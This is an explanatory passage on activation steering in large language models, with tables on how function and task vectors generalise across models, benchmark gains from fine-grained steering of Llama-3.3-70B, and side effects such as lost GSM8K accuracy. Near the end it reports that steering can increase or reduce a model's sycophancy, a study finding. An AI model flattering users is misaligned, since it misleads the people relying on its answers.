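For function and task vectors, they measured accuracy on 11 word tasks as a percentage of the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. These are the shares of model–task combinations that passed each threshold at their best layer.

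| Accuracy relative to five examples | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, full search | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| Above 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| Above 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Searching over layers, heads and strengths raised the share of combinations that reached 90% from 20% to 52%. Much of the apparent failure to generalise therefore comes from the default settings, although nearly half of the combinations still fell short after the search. Anyone who copies a 7B recipe to 70B without a new search will probably get results closer to the default ones in the first column.

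Task vectors may work better in larger models. They worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13B parameters, while results varied more among smaller models. Results for function vectors showed almost no pattern by model size or family. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer counts, widths, attention types and other design choices, but none of these explained which models steering failed in. The models also differ in training data, which the study couldn't control.

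### Task performance and side effects

Steering can improve a 70B model's scores, but there may be little room for improvement. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) adjusts only selected parts of the activations and tests this on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Test | Unsteered | Steered | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 89.5% | 90.7% | 11% |
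| COPA (causes and effects) | 98.6% | 99.2% | 43% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 78.1% | 80.0% | 8% |

The gain on COPA is the smallest in points but removes the largest share of errors. A 7B model that starts with more errors could gain more points from an equally good steering direction, so comparing raw gains between the two sizes would be misleading.

A direction can also steer well while damaging an ability that nobody measured. Raj looked for the strongest steering that lowered scores on three general tests, including MMLU, by no more than 3 percentage points. Of the 55 settings chosen this way, 40 still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. But accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems, which the limit did not cover, fell by an average of 10 points across the chosen settings.

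Success on multiple-choice questions didn't always carry over to free text, either. Positive steering increased sycophancy and negative steering reduced it, but both made hallucination slightly worse. Raj tested no models above 8B and warns that larger ones may behave differently, so a 70B model needs its own checks on free text and on abilities unrelated to the steering direction.
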